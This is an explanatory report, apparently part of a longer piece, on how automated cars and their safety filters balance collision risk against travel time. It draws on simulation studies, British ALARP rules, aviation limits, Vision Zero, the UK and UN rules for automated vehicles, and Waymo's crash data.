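The size of the predicted set has the same effect as the RSS parameters. If the set allows for any pedestrian on the pavement running into the road at any moment, the car has to crawl past all of them. If it includes only people already walking towards the kerb, the car can drive faster but is not guaranteed to avoid a child who suddenly turns towards the road.

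### When no command passes

A check may reject every option because the sensors detect an object late or another driver acts outside the check's assumptions. Rulebooks avoid this by ranking bad outcomes too. Barrier-function filters often allow slack, an amount by which a command may violate the condition in exchange for a penalty.

The penalty turns the hard constraint back into a soft objective, though a heavily weighted one. Xu and colleagues' filter multiplies squared slack by 25 million and a squared change in acceleration by 0.1. If slack is in metres, as their margins are, losing 0.06 mm of margin is penalised as much as changing the planner's acceleration by 1 m/s². They then run an exact check, and the car brakes if the check fails. The one-step filters they tested needed slack in 18–59% of steps, and every collision with those filters came after a step in which no command met the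 condition.

Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose an automated car at 20 m/s has a driver 30 m behind it, at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver stops in time. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at 10 m/s (22 mph). A detection error could therefore cause a collision even when the road ahead is empty. The crash would be just as harmful even though, under RSS, the driver behind would be at fault for following too closely.

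*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes how this danger affects automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Manufacturers tune these systems to almost never brake for a false alarm, so they miss more real obstacles. They also brake late, typically when a collision is less than two seconds away at the current closing speed. A car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s would have to come within 2 cm to trigger the brakes.

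Their alternative is to intervene earlier and build up the braking gradually. At 20 m/s, taking one second to reach 4 m/s² adds about 10 m to the stopping distance, so the car has to keep a longer gap. In return, false alarms do less harm, and the developer can make the system more sensitive to real obstacles.

A filter that can only brake would fail to prevent some collisions that it could avoid by also steering. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that a car that can't avoid a collision by braking may still avoid it by braking and steering together. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says that a car should leave its lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks lane-line rules, as long as it doesn't cause another collision.

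### Measured effects on collisions and travel time

Xu and colleagues tested filters on ten learned driving policies in a simulated roundabout and a simulated intersection. They deliberately took the policies from early in training, when the cars still crashed often. Throughput is the number of vehicles that reached their destination each second, and a fallback is a switch to the backup braking manoeuvre.

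| Filter | Collisions per km | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step barrier function, best of those tested | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup braking whenever a command fails | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier function that looks ahead to a full stop | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The best filter removed all collisions and raised throughput by more than a third, because cars that would have crashed now reached their exits. A check can therefore improve both safety and travel time when the underlying planner is bad. With a good planner there are fewer crashes to prevent, so the delays the check causes matter more. Lowering λ to 0.1 made the filter more cautious than necessary. It intervened earlier and cut throughput from 1.20 to 1.02, although there were no collisions at either setting.

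The same condition works less well as a reward than as a veto. Xu and colleagues penalised policies for violating it during training, then let them drive without a filter. The policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the training map but 0.59 on an unfamiliar one. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also makes RSS a soft objective by building it into a learned driver's reward.

Training with the filter switched on may combine the advantages of both. Xu and colleagues penalised policies whenever the filter corrected them, and the cars had no collisions during this training. When the policies then ran without the filter, their collision rate fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre and their throughput rose.

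Improvements are smaller for some learned planners. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer that refines a planner's trajectories, and collisions on 220 test routes fell from 117 to 97. The cars also drove about a fifth further, so collisions per kilometre fell more sharply, from 8.19 to 5.62. On 36 of the routes, removing the layer's test for overlap between vehicles raised collisions from 10 to 17 but hardly changed the distance driven. Removing the layer's reward for progress cut collisions to 2, but the cars advanced much less.

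Other designs trade speed for safety more openly. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) revises its own unsafe proposals, which reduced collisions by over 20% in simulation but sometimes slowed the car. The paper calls this acceptable because safety should come before "marginal gains in efficiency", but that phrase doesn't specify how large a gain can be and still count as marginal. Safer driving doesn't always require larger gaps between cars. A filter in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sharply reduced collisions while often letting cars drive closer together.

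Safety checks on human drivers have been studied on real roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an insurance industry study in which cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. They contrast this with lowering the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which adds about two thirds to travel time on every trip, even when there is no danger. They also estimate that earlier braking could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but this is a projection by a company that sells such systems.

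Xu and colleagues also compared their filtered policies with human drivers. In recordings of 1,264 vehicles at a German roundabout, they replaced every driver with a policy and kept the same routes and entry times. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and no vehicle collided. The cars saved most of this time before entering the roundabout. Human drivers pulled out half the time when the next car was 3.9 seconds away, whereas the policies reached that rate at 1.4 seconds.

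The policies pulled out whenever the filter allowed it. The filter required only 10 cm between vehicles and, unlike RSS, had no rule about right of way. In one case, a car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. The policies' typical jerk was about four times that of the human drivers. Xu and colleagues had left out all recordings with pedestrians or cyclists, and a pedestrian crossing the exit would need far more than 10 cm of clearance.

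## How regulators, safety standards and robotaxi operators set the balance

Xu and colleagues needed no outside approval for a 10 cm gap between vehicles in their roundabout simulations, but a company that runs cars on public roads has to satisfy regulators. Regulators of chemical plants, pipelines and airliners have been deciding how much safety to require for far longer than regulators of automated cars, and their methods differ in how much weight they give to cost and delay.

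### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law requires the operators of hazardous sites to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the usual definition in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. An operator must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

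This weighing takes place below an upper limit. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for British pipeline operators, gives HSE's three bands for a person's yearly risk of death:

- **Above 1 in 10,000** for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, the risk is unacceptable except for exceptional reasons.
- **Between that limit and 1 in a million**, the risk is tolerable if it is ALARP.
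- **Below 1 in a million**, the risk is broadly acceptable, and following good practice is usually enough.

In the running example, a passenger who takes two trips a day at the slow setting and bears 30% of the risk has a yearly risk of about 4 in a million. That falls in the middle band, where an operator has to consider further precautions.

To judge a precaution, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides its cost by the value of the harm it prevents. The operator may omit the precaution if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE's example is a chemical plant with a 25-year life and a 1-in-100,000 chance of an explosion each year:

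| Harm in an explosion | People | Value per person | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support spending up to £9,283 to eliminate the risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000.

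HSE has no formula for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends 10 to pipeline companies that have not already set their own. It puts the value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million, so a company using both figures would pay up to £25 million to prevent one death.

HSE wrote these rules for workplaces, but the same arithmetic applies to the running example. The slow trip takes a minute longer, worth 33 cents, and removes a risk worth 14 cents, a ratio of 2.4. The operator could choose the fast trip if the factor were 2, but would have to choose the slow one if it were 3 or 10. These factors in effect raise the official rate of about 80 years of travel time per death to 160, 240 or 800 years. ALARP therefore uses an exchange rate that favours safety and rises with the risk,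 but no saving justifies a risk above the upper limit.

Two details in HSE's checklist would make the fast trip harder to defend. Some inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, and HSE is not persuaded by a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the possible error. A ratio of 2.4 is only a fifth above a disproportion factor of 2. HSE also lets operators count their own costs but not those of the public. A robotaxi company could presumably count the income it loses when each trip ties up a car for another minute, but not the passenger's lost time. If a car earned $12 an hour after running costs, the minute would be worth 20 cents, or 1.4 times the value of the risk removed, so even a disproportion factor of 2 would require the slow trip.

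*ALARP—What does it really mean?* explains that the gross disproportion test can require safety measures that cost much more than they are worth, whereas conventional analysis approves a measure only if its benefits at least equal its costs. Economists can object that the £25 million that prevents one death beside a pipeline might prevent ten elsewhere. But a pipeline company that keeps the money has no duty to spend it on preventing those ten deaths, and the people living beside the pipeline don't receive its profits. A disproportion factor works much like the higher price for imposed risks discussed earlier, and it needs the same kind of moral defence.

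### Failure limits in civil aviation

Aircraft regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of failure, according to how bad its effects would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these approximate limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Inconvenience | No limit |
| Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
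| Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A manufacturer can't justify exceeding a limit by showing that compliance would be expensive or would make flights slower. For the worst category, it must also show that no single failure could cause an outcome that severe. Practicality matters in one part of the rules, which requires manufacturers to eliminate, "to the extent practical", significant failures that can stay hidden until something else goes wrong. The FAA has separate criteria for accepting those that remain.

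The figure of 1 in a billion is derived from a less demanding overall aim in aviation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, that aim is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. If an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen at most once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed one death per billion hours for automated cars, which applies the limit for a single failure to all fatal collisions together. In the running example, the risk is 1.2 deaths per 10 million hours for the slow trip and 2 per 10 million for the fast trip.

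Aviation's limits suit equipment better than they suit a planner. An aircraft designer can install a second computer or hydraulic line, which adds expense and weight but hardly lengthens the flight. Car designers can do the same with brakes and cameras. But a car whose equipment never fails can still pass a line of parked cars too fast to stop for a child who steps out, and engineers can't work out a safe speed from a limit on brake failures.

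### Vision Zero

Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in October 1997, gives guidance on speed. *Vision Zero - An ethical approach to safety and mobility* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) sets out its principles, including that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Tingvall and Haworth conclude that mobility has to follow from safety. A country that wants faster travel must first build safer roads and vehicles.

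The policy accepts that people will make mistakes and crash. Its aim is to prevent crashes from exceeding what a human body can withstand without death or lasting injury. Tingvall and Haworth derive long-term maximum speeds from this principle, assuming well-designed vehicles and that everyone wears a seat belt:

| Possible collision | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Car with pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Car with the side of another car | 50 km/h |
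| Head-on between cars | 70 km/h |
| Only with the road's own structures | 100 km/h or more |

These limits restrict the severity of crashes rather than their probability. A road with a barrier between the carriageways may have a high speed limit, while a street where pedestrians can step into traffic has a low one even if they rarely do. A junction redesign can also count as an improvement even if it causes more crashes, as long as fewer of them are serious. This often happens when a roundabout replaces traffic lights.

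A planner could treat the speeds in the table as hard limits. The robotaxi in Santa Monica, at 17 mph (27 km/h), would have been within the 30 km/h limit. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 48 seconds per kilometre. At the official American rate, that delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a death by at least 2 in 100 million per kilometre, while Vision Zero requires it wherever cars and pedestrians can meet. Developers still have to decide which roads those are. If they include every road that someone might conceivably cross, the limit becomes 30 km/h almost everywhere.

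Time can also still be traded for money. Tingvall and Haworth describe a choice between lower speeds and investment in safer roads, and a government with a limited budget has to decide how many barriers and separate crossings the saved hours are worth. Even with safety held fixed, that decision requires putting a value on time.

The economist Rune Elvik (1999), in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?*, argued that a large enough programme to eliminate road deaths could kill more people than it saves. Poorer people die younger on average, so a policy that lowers incomes may cause deaths that no one links to it. Elvik designed a hypothetical programme for Norway that would cut yearly road deaths from about 300 to 90. He assumed one extra death for every 25 million Norwegian kroner of lost income, the lowest estimate, and calculated that the programme would cause 1,355 other deaths a year,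 for a net increase of 1,145.

That result depends heavily on the estimate. The figures imply a yearly loss of about 34 billion kroner. At the top of Elvik's range, 317 million kroner per death, that loss would cause about 107 deaths, and the programme would save about 100 lives on balance. At roughly 160 million kroner per death, the programme would cause as many deaths as it prevents. Elvik acknowledges that no study fully meets the usual criteria for showing that lower income causes the extra deaths. He concludes only that nobody can rule out that the effort would be counterproductive.

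Defenders reply that Vision Zero was never meant to override every other aim immediately, since that would require stopping all traffic today. They see each compromise between safety and mobility as temporary and unsatisfactory, as police forces see the number of murders. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* similarly compares road traffic with rail, shipping and air travel, where people take it for granted that accidents should not kill anyone.

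The reply shows that the policy isn't absurd, but it doesn't settle how a planner should trade safety against travel time now. Even if a government calls today's speeds temporary while it rebuilds the roads, the software still has to choose a speed for the roads as they are.

### The British standard of a careful and competent driver

Rules for automated vehicles mostly compare the car with a human driver instead of putting a price on collision risk or setting an absolute limit on it. Under section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without them. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until the statement has taken effect.

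The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, published for consultation in June. They include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. None concerns journey time. Under one principle, vehicles should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and other people. Taken literally, this would require vehicles to stay parked, so an assessor has to read it alongside the comparison with a competent driver, who accepts some risk in order to travel.

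In the consultation, "delay" refers to the arrival of the technology. The department proposes a standard equal to careful and competent driving, and argues that a higher one would slow deployment and postpone the reduction in crashes. This is a trade-off between safety now and safety later, rather than between safety and travel time. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that slow, overcautious automated cars might provoke human drivers into aggression.

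The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision rates differ between types of road. Its draft instead relies on behaviour that examiners can test, and officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. British examiners can fail a learner for undue hesitation. If the adapted framework keeps this fault, it would penalise a car for delay, such as waiting at a junction for a needlessly large gap.

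A safety standard based on human drivers adopts the trade-off those drivers make between risk and time. Careful and competent drivers still accept some risk to save time when they overtake cyclists or pull out into gaps. If Redelmeier and Bayoumi are right that Americans drive too fast even for their own good, and careful British drivers have a similar tendency, that tendency would become part of the standard.

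Comparing the car with a human driver also lets a developer use better software to shorten trips. On the main road from the section on risk limits, risk rises with the fourth power of speed. If an automated car had half the human driver's risk at any given speed, it could drive there at 59 km/h with the same risk as the human at 50, and finish a 10 km trip in about 10 minutes instead of 12. If the speed limit allowed it, a standard of equal safety would let the developer choose any speed from 50 km/h, at half the human's risk, to 59 km/h.

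RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that fleet-wide comparisons can also mask important differences, since human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. A fleet could match careful drivers on average by being much safer on main roads and somewhat more dangerous near schools. Under the draft, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which partly addresses this problem, though the draft doesn't define "disproportionate".

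The UK consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Parliament must approve the final statement of safety principles.

### International rules and "unreasonable risk"

The United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Their general standard, which the Department for Transport quotes, is that the system must be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver. This again defines safety by comparison, and the standard as worded sets no exchange rate between risk and travel time.

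Most of the regulation's requirements concern how a manufacturer shows that its system is safe. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the evidence supports its claims. It must also monitor the vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel technical regulation with similar requirements. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US all endorsed the new rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

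The European Union already had its own rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of acceptable risk, but lets manufacturers justify other measures. Both trips in the running example would exceed that rate. A developer could also lower the hourly rate by making a journey take longer, without making it safer. If the fast trip carried the same risk as the slow one, 2 in 100 million, its hourly rate would be 11% higher because it takes less time.

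In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which don't set a trade-off between an automated car's speed and its risk. Federal law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall when a defect creates such a risk. Since 2021, the agency has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

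Industry safety cases, including Waymo's, use the same phrase and aim to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". The engineering standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral ideas. This definition alone doesn't set a limit or specify a comparison, so a company might treat a risk as reasonable because it is below some number, because careful drivers take it, or because removing it would add too much travel time. Two safety cases could use the same words but rest on different trade-off rates, and an assessor could discover this only by asking what each company would have had to give up to make its car safer.

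### Speed profiles and assertive driving

Within the law, companies largely choose the balance themselves, and some let customers make part of the choice. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to its driving software, which a human driver must monitor. Tesla described the profile as faster and quicker to change lanes than its Hurry profile. More cautious drivers could choose Chill or Sloth. NHTSA said that it had contacted Tesla for more information and that the driver remained responsible for obeying traffic law.

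A profile of this kind works like the passenger settings that Surmann and colleagues tried in simulation, except that other people on a real road bear part of any added risk. Nobody can work out the exchange rate between travel time and crash risk from a profile's name. To calculate it, an independent researcher would need to know how much time each profile saves on the same routes and how many crashes it adds. The researcher would also have to allow for the possibility that people who choose Mad Max watch the road more or less closely than those who choose Sloth.

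Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to share the responsibility. In 2025 the company said it was making its cars more assertive so that they could cope with busy streets such as those in San Francisco. Assertive driving can be safer where hesitation confuses other drivers, but it can also mean accepting smaller gaps in traffic, so the company's description isn't enough to tell whether a particular change traded safety for time or improved both.

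Regulators have responded mainly to specific conduct. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had passed stopped school buses, which American law forbids. That case was comparatively simple because the rule is clear and applies however much time the car would save by passing. The federal investigation into the Santa Monica collision is harder because no rule specifies how far below the speed limit the robotaxi should have been driving.

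The choice of road sometimes affects trip time far more than driving style does. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and said they could cut some journey times by as much as half. The claim compares one Waymo route with another, so it doesn't show whether a robotaxi is faster or slower than a human driver on the same trip. At the official American rate, cutting a ride from 40 minutes to 20 would justify an added risk of up to 48 in 100 million, sixteen times the total risk of the fast trip in the running example. An operator using that rate might reasonably take a passenger on a freeway but refuse to save five seconds beside parked cars.

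### What the crash data can establish

The best-known safety figures for robotaxis come from Waymo. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reported these reductions in crashes:

| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Serious injury | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
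| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

A separate analysis of insurance claims covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Insurance claims are a useful check because claimants have no reason to protect Waymo's reputation, but Waymo also supplied the data for this analysis. Peer review helps by letting outside researchers examine the method, but an independent count of the crashes and miles would be a stronger check.

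The department concludes that current deployments seem to perform better than an average human driver, but cautions that the findings concern one operator and may not apply in Britain. The findings also don't show that the cars match a careful and competent driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

Deaths are too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over that distance.

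These comparisons count crashes per mile but not travel time. Suppose an 85% reduction applied to deaths too, and the national average death rate applied to the streets where robotaxis drive. The risk of a death would then fall by about 1 in 100 million per mile. If preventing one death is worth 80 years of travel time, that reduction would justify a delay of up to 26 seconds per mile, or about two minutes on a five-mile trip. It would justify a robotaxi taking one minute longer than a human driver on that trip, but not five minutes longer, unless passengers minded the time much less than drivers do or the avoided injuries made up the difference.

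Even if it included trip times, a comparison with human drivers would not show that the operator had chosen well among the available settings. A car could be far safer than a human driver and still skip a precaution that adds little travel time, such as taking nine extra seconds to pass a line of parked cars near a school. To judge the choice, a regulator would need the operator's own estimates of risk and travel time at several settings of the same software.
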